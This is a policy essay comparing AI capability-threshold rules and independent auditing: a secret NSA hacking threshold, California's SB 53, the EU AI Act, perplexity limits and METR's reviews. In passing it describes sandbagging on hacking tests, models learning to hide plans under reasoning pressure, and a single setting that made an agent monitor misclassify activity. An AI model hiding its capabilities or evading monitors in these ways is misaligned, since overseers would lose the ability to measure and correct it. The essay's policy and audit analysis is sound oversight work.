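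The secret part is much harder to challenge. A citizens' group near California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant asked for a closed hearing at which its representatives could use sensitive information about a possible terrorist attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2011.

Secrecy also made it hard to see how much the industry had influenced the NRC's definition of the threat that plants had to prepare for. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The GAO warned that the decision could appear to be based on what plants could afford to defend against rather than on what terrorists might do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a similar chance to influence the AI framework when they commented on its draft,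 but no auditor has published an account of what changed as a result.

AI regulation has only some of the features that make the nuclear rule work.

| Nuclear plants | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a licence to operate | No licence | No licence, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No licence |
| Have vetted staff who know the protected details | Officials decide whom to tell | Not needed, because the threshold is public | Not needed, because the threshold is public |
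| Undergo compulsory inspection | The NSA tests models that developers offer | The AI Office can test models, but has apparently not yet done so | No power to test models |
| Can challenge the regulator in court, as outsiders can to a limited extent | The order creates no right to sue | Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court | Courts decide whether to impose penalties |

The EU comes closest to having the necessary powers but has no secret threshold, while the US order has the threshold but lacks most of the other requirements. Vetted staff would be easier to supply than legal powers, because large AI companies could get security clearances for a few employees, whereas compulsory inspection would require a statute.

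Every nuclear operator knows that the design basis threat applies to its plant, and only the required strength of its defences is secret, whereas the secret part of the executive order decides whether a model is covered at all. A law that copied the nuclear approach could use a public test, such as training compute and revenue, to determine which developers had to submit their models. It could describe the dangerous capability in general terms and leave the tasks and exact score to a protected annex. M's developer and the public would then know that M had to be submitted, but an attacker would still not see the tasks.

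The annex would have to be revised much more often than its nuclear counterpart, since a set of hacking tasks can become too easy within months. Each revision would be another secret decision. Congress could limit the problem by requiring an outside audit of the annex or by making the agency publish old versions once they were no longer useful to attackers.

### What outsiders cannot do with a secret threshold

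A secret threshold can be useful to those who know it. The NSA can concentrate on the few models that worry it most. M's developer can repair its safeguards before launch, and trusted partners can fix their systems before criminals get access to M. If officials explain the threshold clearly, the developer can also judge whether its next model is likely to need a month of review.

Courts have much less basis for reviewing the threshold. A judge can decide whether the government must release the framework, but the order gives M's developer no legal claim that the NSA set the threshold in the wrong place. Judges can handle secret rules. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit privately read a confidential airport security directive before rejecting a traveller's challenge to identification checks. But someone must first have a legal claim to which the secret rule is relevant, and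 a voluntary review seldom produces one.

A buyer such as a hospital could not tell whether M had scored below the threshold, had scored above it and gone through the 30-day review, or had never been submitted, because M would be on sale in all three cases. If the developer advertised that M had completed a federal review, the hospital still would not know which tests M had taken or whether the reviewers had asked for changes. Londoño also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. The answer is not in the order or in the reported contents of the framework.

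Legislators have a similar problem when they write other rules. A California legislator who wanted state law to start where federal review stops could not find out where that was. The state might therefore duplicate the NSA's work on hacking, or assume that the federal framework covered biological weapons when the classified test measures only cyber ability. Protect Democracy supported its request with a declaration from California state senator Josh Becker, and its lawyers argued that state legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

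## Whether public rules specify process in place of capability thresholds, and why

No public law or code in the United States or the EU sets a test score at which a developer's duties begin. Those that mention capability thresholds mostly let companies choose them, and the one threshold that American officials have set is classified. Two state bills included bans on releasing models that carried too much risk of disaster, whatever their test scores, but neither ban is in force.

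### What each text fixes

| Text | What it fixes about capability | Who decides where the line is | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed September 2024) | No score, but a ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Legislators define the harm, the developer judges the risk, and a court can disagree | Attorney general and outside auditors |
| First RAISE Act (New York, signed December 2025, replaced March 2026) | A similar ban | As in SB 1047 | Attorney general and homeland security division |
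| SB 53 (California, in force) | Nothing | Developer | No official has a specific right to the unredacted framework |
| RAISE Act from January 2027 | Nothing | Developer | Same as SB 53, unless the new state office asks for more |
| EU AI Act | Abilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Legislators, with some power for the Commission to adjust | Commission and AI Office |
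| EU code of practice | No level, but the developer's own levels must be measurable | Developer | AI Office |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified threshold for hacking ability | NSA director | Federal government |

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The developer must still follow its own framework, so a private threshold gains some legal force. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 80 of its 100 hacking tasks, and its model M solves 83. The developer must then apply those safeguards to M. If it had set the threshold at 90, it could comply with the law without applying them.

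The EU code (Samwald et al.) gives developers less freedom. It requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Signatories must also describe the safeguards each tier would call for and estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier they have reached so far. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

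The code therefore contains a rule for stopping, which SB 53 does not, but the company decides where to stop. M's developer could set its tier at 95 tasks. It would have to justify that number to officials who had also read M's results, which constrains the developer, but the code gives those officials no number to compare it with.

SB 1047 instead banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The ban covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. A company could not escape it by choosing a lenient threshold, because a court could still find the risk unreasonable. But the bill did not specify how likely a critical harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable, so M's developer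 could not have known from the text whether 83 was too high.

Early drafts of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, came closer to a public capability threshold. They also covered models likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations could in 2024. One draft let a developer determine before training that a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Legislators later dropped both the benchmark comparison and the exemption.

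Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis for the California State Assembly, he objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban on release and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

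Bans based on harm may return at the federal level. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in October 2026 that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but only to determine which risks a developer must consider. The "imminent" requirement would be hard to meet for M, because a model can have the ability for months before anyone misuses it.

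### Compute as a public stand-in for capability

All these laws still have to define which models they cover, and most do so by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations became common after President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. Counting operations appealed to legislators because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because a company can estimate the number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

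The EU AI Act relies less on compute than California's law does. Its legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to meet this test, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its benchmark results, number of users and other features. In California, the operation count is the only test for a model. A foundation model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is outside the law even if everyone agrees that it is better at hacking than any person or other model.

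California's legislators expected the numerical threshold in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) to become outdated, so the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under Section 22757.14, the department must favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

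The preference for verifiable definitions favours compute thresholds over capability thresholds, at least in principle. Checking M's score of 83 means rerunning the tests on an unprotected version, while checking its training compute requires knowing how many chips the company used, how long they ran and how efficiently. Outsiders can sometimes guess these from purchases, electricity use and the price of the finished model. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish how many operations they used in training, so people who know the legal limit may still be unable to tell whether a given model exceeds it.

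### What Anthropic's figures mean for coverage

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

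The figures are low even when the later stages of training are counted. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, according to a clarification described in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts it, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. If M's developer used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its original training run and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> would bring M under the law.

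California's count may still leave out some computing, because SB 53 does not mention the operations a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to train a larger model whose answers a smaller one learns to imitate. The AI Act's preamble expressly counts the generation of artificial data. The first RAISE Act covered models that learned to imitate a frontier model if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million.

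Anthropic is probably still a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because a company qualifies if it has trained a single model above the threshold or started a run that it intends to take above it. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who commented on backslashN's post, thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and several earlier Opus models having taken less, though he is guessing as an outsider.

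But most of SB 53's duties apply to each frontier model, so they do not extend to a covered company's other products. Suppose M took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total and its developer also has a larger model, N, above the threshold.

- The developer owes a transparency report on N but not on M.
- Its published framework has to apply to N. It can leave M out.
- It must send the state summaries of the risks from using N internally, and nothing about M.
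- If M causes a disaster, the company does not have to report it as a critical safety incident, though the law encourages it to.
- The ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a false claim about M's hacking ability would probably not breach it.

If the developer had never trained or started training a model like N, SB 53 would not apply to it. By Kaplan's figures, California did not require transparency reports for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing company could stop.

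The EU's lower threshold works better. M, at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, is six times over it, so the EU would require M's developer to do a full risk assessment even though M falls below California's threshold. That margin may not last, since Anthropic also said that in many cases its models had used considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup>. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 let developers get the same results with about a third as much computing. One improvement of that size would cut a model that used to need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to California's threshold. Two more would cut it to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, almost down to the EU's.

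The episode also shows how much the public depends on private information to tell whether a model meets a compute threshold. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but after Kaplan's statement considered explanations in which they took a quarter of that. Anyone relying on the earlier estimate would have thought SB 53 covered those models.

The Department of Technology now has several options, all with drawbacks. It could recommend a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but that would cover more companies. The technology investor David Sacks raised this objection to the Anthropic bill, which uses the same figure, warning that it would eventually cover AI startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The department could instead recommend a spending threshold. A Michigan bill would cover anyone who had spent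 at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A spending threshold would cover an efficient model from a rich laboratory, but the accounts that prove the spending are usually confidential too.

A better fix might be to keep 10<sup>26</sup> for deciding which companies are frontier developers, but apply the duties to every general-purpose model they release that is about as capable as their covered models. Each company would have to compare the models itself, but it could no longer avoid reporting on a strong model just because it was trained with less compute.

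### When regulators choose process duties

Coglianese and Lazer's theory suggests that AI laws would rely heavily on process duties even without industry pressure on legislators. They relate the choice of rule to how much the regulated firms differ and how well the regulator can measure results.

| | Regulator can measure results | Regulator struggles to measure results |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are much alike | Results rule or design rule | Design rule |
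| Firms differ a good deal | Results rule | Process duty |

When firms differ and an inspector has nothing useful to measure, the government can still require each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan, because the firm knows its operations better than any official does.

A chemical plant, for example, can go ten years without an explosion and still be dangerous, so an inspector can't predict much about next year by counting past explosions. American regulators therefore require chemical companies to analyse their hazards and maintain safety procedures. AI catastrophes are also rare, so a rule based on results would have to use something like M's hacking score instead of actual harm.

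Frontier developers fit the same corner of the table fairly well. Their safeguards and release practices differ, and they change their methods often. A law that prescribed one kind of filter could become useless within a year, and a regulator would find it hard to measure the danger that remained. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's choice in similar terms in *Trust but Verify*, writing that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise.

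In the theory, secrecy matters because it affects the regulator's ability to measure results. This requires that a good test exists and that the regulator can use it. Confidentiality affects only the regulator's access, so if the tests are bad, even full disclosure will not produce a sound threshold.

Coglianese and Lazer also discuss a drawback of process duties, which is that a firm may write a plan to satisfy the inspector and then do what it would have done anyway, especially if the danger falls mostly on other people. The regulator therefore still needs some evidence about results to tell a serious plan from a sham. For example, M's developer can produce a well-organised assessment that uses weak prompts and puts M at 61 tasks.

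### How much of this secrecy explains

The quality of the tests is probably the strongest rival explanation. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The foundation Open Philanthropy had earlier warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. Both groups want good tests and work on them or fund them, so their pessimism carries some weight.

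Models also change too quickly for a statute to rely on a fixed score. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and in September OpenAI's Astra scored 100%. A law with a 90% threshold on that benchmark would have worked for a few weeks. After that, every leading model might have exceeded the threshold, leaving the law unable to distinguish a very dangerous model from a slightly dangerous one. An agency can replace a test faster than a legislature can, but only if the legislature gives it that power.

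Process duties also let legislators avoid choosing a capability threshold, which they may fear getting wrong more than they fear having none. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition set too broadly puts unnecessary burdens on fairly harmless models. A company blocked by a mistaken threshold will complain immediately and by name, but the people a missing threshold would have protected won't, because they do not know who they are.

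Industry pressure certainly affected the American laws. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue level for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. They also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered, and replaced it with the yearly recommendations. Keeping that power would have given California a faster way to respond to Kaplan's figures.

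However, lobbying explains the lack of audits better than it explains the lack of a capability score. SB 1047 was a much tougher bill, and its sponsors wanted to stop dangerous releases, but its final version had no capability score either and referred instead to "unreasonable risk".

The EU's AI Office can read unredacted frameworks, ask for transcripts and test models, yet the EU has not published a capability level. Its code requires companies to set measurable tiers but does not set a level itself. This suggests that regulators' lack of access is not the main obstacle, since otherwise the EU should have been the first to publish one.

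The test is weaker than it looks. The code dates from July 2025, and the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so the drafters had to work mostly with public evidence. They also needed companies to sign. Meta refused even the final version, and more companies might have refused if it had set a fixed number. The next revision will be a better test, because the AI Office should have read many Model Reports by then. If the code still lets companies define every tier, secrecy will look like a minor cause of the missing thresholds.

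The American executive order is evidence to the contrary, because officials appear to have produced the hacking threshold it called for. The NSA has skilled testers and access to secret information, so immature science evidently did not rule out a threshold for hacking. But the review is voluntary and nobody outside can examine the threshold, so the NSA could accept a rougher number than a legislature that had to defend its choice in court. Hacking is also the easiest dangerous ability to score, since a program either takes control of the machine or does not. No agency has set a comparable threshold for biology, where nobody can safely run the final experiment.

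California's recent change of direction suggests that public evidence also matters. Newsom ordered new safety plans in September 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November his administration published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should also require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown.

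Between the veto and the recommendations, officials learned, mostly from disclosures by the companies or the victims, that models had broken into other people's systems. The science of evaluation had not suddenly matured in that time. If the break-ins had stayed confidential, the governor would have had a harder time justifying mandatory standards. Even so, his announcement proposes no capability score.

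Secrecy seems to be a secondary reason why no public law sets a numerical capability threshold. Even with full disclosure, poor tests and fast change would keep most legislatures from choosing one, and lobbying has removed several of the tools that could have compensated for secrecy. Secrecy does more to keep thresholds out of later laws. SB 53 should generate evidence for those laws, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain, but it lets companies submit and publish summaries, which may never show where a threshold ought to go.

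### One rule written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to deal with the danger that M will help people break into computer networks. It could write the rule as a process duty:

*Before releasing a model, a developer must assess whether the model could help someone break into protected computer systems. It must record its methods and results, apply the safeguards in its published framework, and publish a summary.*

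It could write a public threshold:

*A developer may not release a model that solves more than 80 of the 100 tasks in the schedule with its safeguards removed, unless the agency has approved those safeguards.*

Or it could publish the rule and protect the test, much as nuclear regulators protect the details of the attack that a power plant must withstand:

*A developer may not release a model that can take over a defended company network without human help, unless the agency has approved its safeguards. The agency decides this with the tests and score in a protected annex. Any developer above the compute and revenue limits must submit its models, and may learn the score.*

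| | Process duty | Public threshold | Protected annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Can check that it followed its own steps | Can run the tasks and learn its score before asking anyone | Knows the passing score but has to wait for the agency to run the tasks |
| Regulator | Can check that the records exist and match the framework, but has no basis for calling 83 too high | Can rerun the tasks and compare the result with 80, but may not know whether M trained on them | Can test M on tasks that M has not seen |
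| Court | Can decide whether the company carried out the required steps | Can decide whether the agency counted correctly and whether M passed 80 | Can read the annex in private, if the law lets the developer sue |
| Citizen | Can compare the summary with the framework | Can argue that 80 is too high or low, but cannot repeat the test without safeguards | Can argue about the described ability, but sees neither the tasks nor the score |

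Under the process duty, the developer can sell M as soon as it has done the work it promised. The 83 may alarm the regulator, but the developer can answer that its framework sets the threshold at 90.

The public threshold gives everyone a number to argue about, but statistical noise makes M a borderline case. If the agency has to show that the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 80, a model would have to solve 88 tasks before the ban applied, and M could go on sale. The legislature could reduce the noise by requiring 1,000 tasks. A model that solved 830 of them would have an interval of roughly 80.5% to 85.2%, entirely above the threshold. But writing 1,000 good hacking tasks is expensive, and publishing them would soon make them useless for testing.

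Publishing the threshold also helps citizens less than it seems to, because a researcher who buys access to M can reproduce only the 6. Enforcing a fully public rule therefore still requires confidential access.

For hacking, the protected annex is probably the best of the three options, because it keeps the tasks useful without hiding which ability the law restricts. It also requires the most from the agency, which needs legal power to demand the model, skilled staff and a secure place to test it. If a legislature could not supply the staff, the process duty would be better than an annex that nobody updated.

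### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to calculate than a hacking score and reflects ability more closely than a count of operations. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

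A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this root, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, which here is ln 4, or about 1.39.

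Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, using passages the model has not seen. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train will get a lower perplexity from the same number of operations. A perplexity limit would therefore reflect the improvement that let so many Claude models stay under 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

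Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The two rivals could have tried to protect this information as a trade secret, and no law required them to publish it.

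The numbers are hard to compare between companies. If another model split the four-token passage into two longer tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16, even though it predicted the text equally well. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same text. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve may partly come from how the company measured it.

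Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning after pretraining. He compared models on Anthropic's internal capability index, using figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
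| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, so better | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same as one another | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measured loss on different text and that the index combines tests run under different settings, so small gaps may not mean much, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here, since they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

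Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model stayed just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. M's developer would have a similar reason to make M do badly on a hacking test, but outside testers might draw out the hidden ability. The developer could worsen M's perplexity figure without hiding anything that customers would notice.

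He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, then move ahead very quickly once it lifted.

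Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry legislators, but they would be much harder for companies to reduce to a figure that rivals could compare. Anthropic's proposal would also give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes, because outsiders could not check most of these measurements from a published chart.

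## Independent checking of evidence that stays secret

A published chart is hard to check, but a developer can show the records behind it to a trusted outsider who publishes only a conclusion. Companies already do this in financial audits, where an auditor reads ledgers that competitors never see and publishes an opinion for investors. An AI evaluator could likewise read the transcripts in which the hypothetical model M solved 83 of 100 hacking tasks, and then tell the public whether the developer had described M honestly.

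### METR's reviews of redacted reports

The best-documented case involves Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, both the full draft and the version it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines how much Anthropic cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it fairly balanced them against the public interest, and whether the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report.

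Anthropic made fairly small redactions, covering how it trains its models and filters their data, how successive models differ, and the status of its internal research. The company cited misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR found the redactions "justified on balance". METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, which readers usually can't check for themselves.

Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. It included Anthropic's estimate of how far it had scaled up "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. METR agreed that the estimate should stay private but asked for a summary of what was missing, and the final report states that METR had seen the estimate.

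The review also led Anthropic to correct its evidence. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its plans. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR disclosed several limits of its review. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication, though METR says the company changed nothing. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen those answers, in case the company had misrepresented something, but had interviewed only one by publication. It also could not verify the compute estimates, so on that point the public was relying on METR's word, which rested on Anthropic's.

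METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports. Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

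These reviews resemble the check on redactions that Hattingh wants attorneys general to carry out, except that METR cannot order a company to restore a passage. Anthropic also volunteered for review, and a company that had cut something embarrassing could choose not to invite a reviewer.

### What an evaluator gains from more access

External evaluators run their own tests instead of reading a company's account of its tests. The EU code of practice requires signatories to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access and match them to phrases in the code.

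| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, and minimal information about it | A minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information | A significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
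| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

More access mainly makes testers less likely to miss something. Suppose M takes over a certain server in 5% of its attempts. Testers with time for ten attempts have about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while with 60 attempts the chance is about 95%. An attacker can keep trying for as long as the safeguards allow. Log-probabilities can show that M nearly chose the right command, where a transcript would record only a failure. Training M further can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reach. Extra time also prevents false alarms, since testers can repeat a surprising success and check whether a faulty task caused it.

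The security risks rise too. Someone who can retrain M and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use the unprotected model to plan an attack. Someone with full access could also tamper with M or steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. Protected hardware could eventually let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

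What evaluators can publish depends on their contracts, which are usually confidential. They also rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

### What four levels of audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine the company as well as the model, using confidential information to verify developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted copy.

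Each report would include an AI Assurance Level (AAL), a rating of how far readers should trust the conclusion. The access levels above describe only what an evaluator can see.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could assert | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of the model and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that M can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
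| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some view of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents and staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to every model, process and decision | "The company has not hidden any training run above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
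| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and they cited METR's work on the sabotage report as one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

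An AAL-1 auditor could run the 100 tasks on an unprotected copy of M and confirm the 83, but would have to take the developer's word that this was the model on sale. An AAL-2 auditor would check that it was. Neither auditor could rule out that the developer had a stronger model it kept to itself.

An audit can be right about M and still give a misleading picture of the company. M might be safe in a chat window but dangerous once the developer connects it to tools that run commands. If the developer adds those tools a week after the audit, the certificate no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

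Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit from demand for audits. The cost estimates are also very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges. Even so, several million dollars a year is a small expense for any company with revenue above $500 million, the threshold for California's heavier duties.

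### Evaluators working inside the company

Some evidence is hard to send to an outside evaluator because it consists of how a company's systems behave from day to day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, usually in the company's offices.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made it much less likely to check that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

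METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed to an ongoing arrangement. The September paper recommends that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact only sensitive information, while the evaluator would control the conclusions and say whether any redactions affected them. These are good terms that would make METR's redaction reviews routine.

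The paper also mentions a much worse option, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings were published. Developers would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad, so the public reports would make the industry look safer than it was. A company that wants credit for hosting evaluators should at least have to disclose any assessment it ended early.

### Research centres as federal assessors

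The classified test under Executive Order 14409 needs a checker with security clearance, which an ordinary auditor would not have. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are outside organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

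The centres already have secure facilities, experts in AI and cybersecurity, and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would give the NSA a second opinion on its threshold. But the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which would pay the centres, so they would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the officials whose work they checked. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department pay the centres or by letting them report to a congressional committee.

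The public would probably not see the assessments, because the test is classified. Under the Federation's plan, the public would see only the criteria for trusted partners, which would depend on what a partner does.

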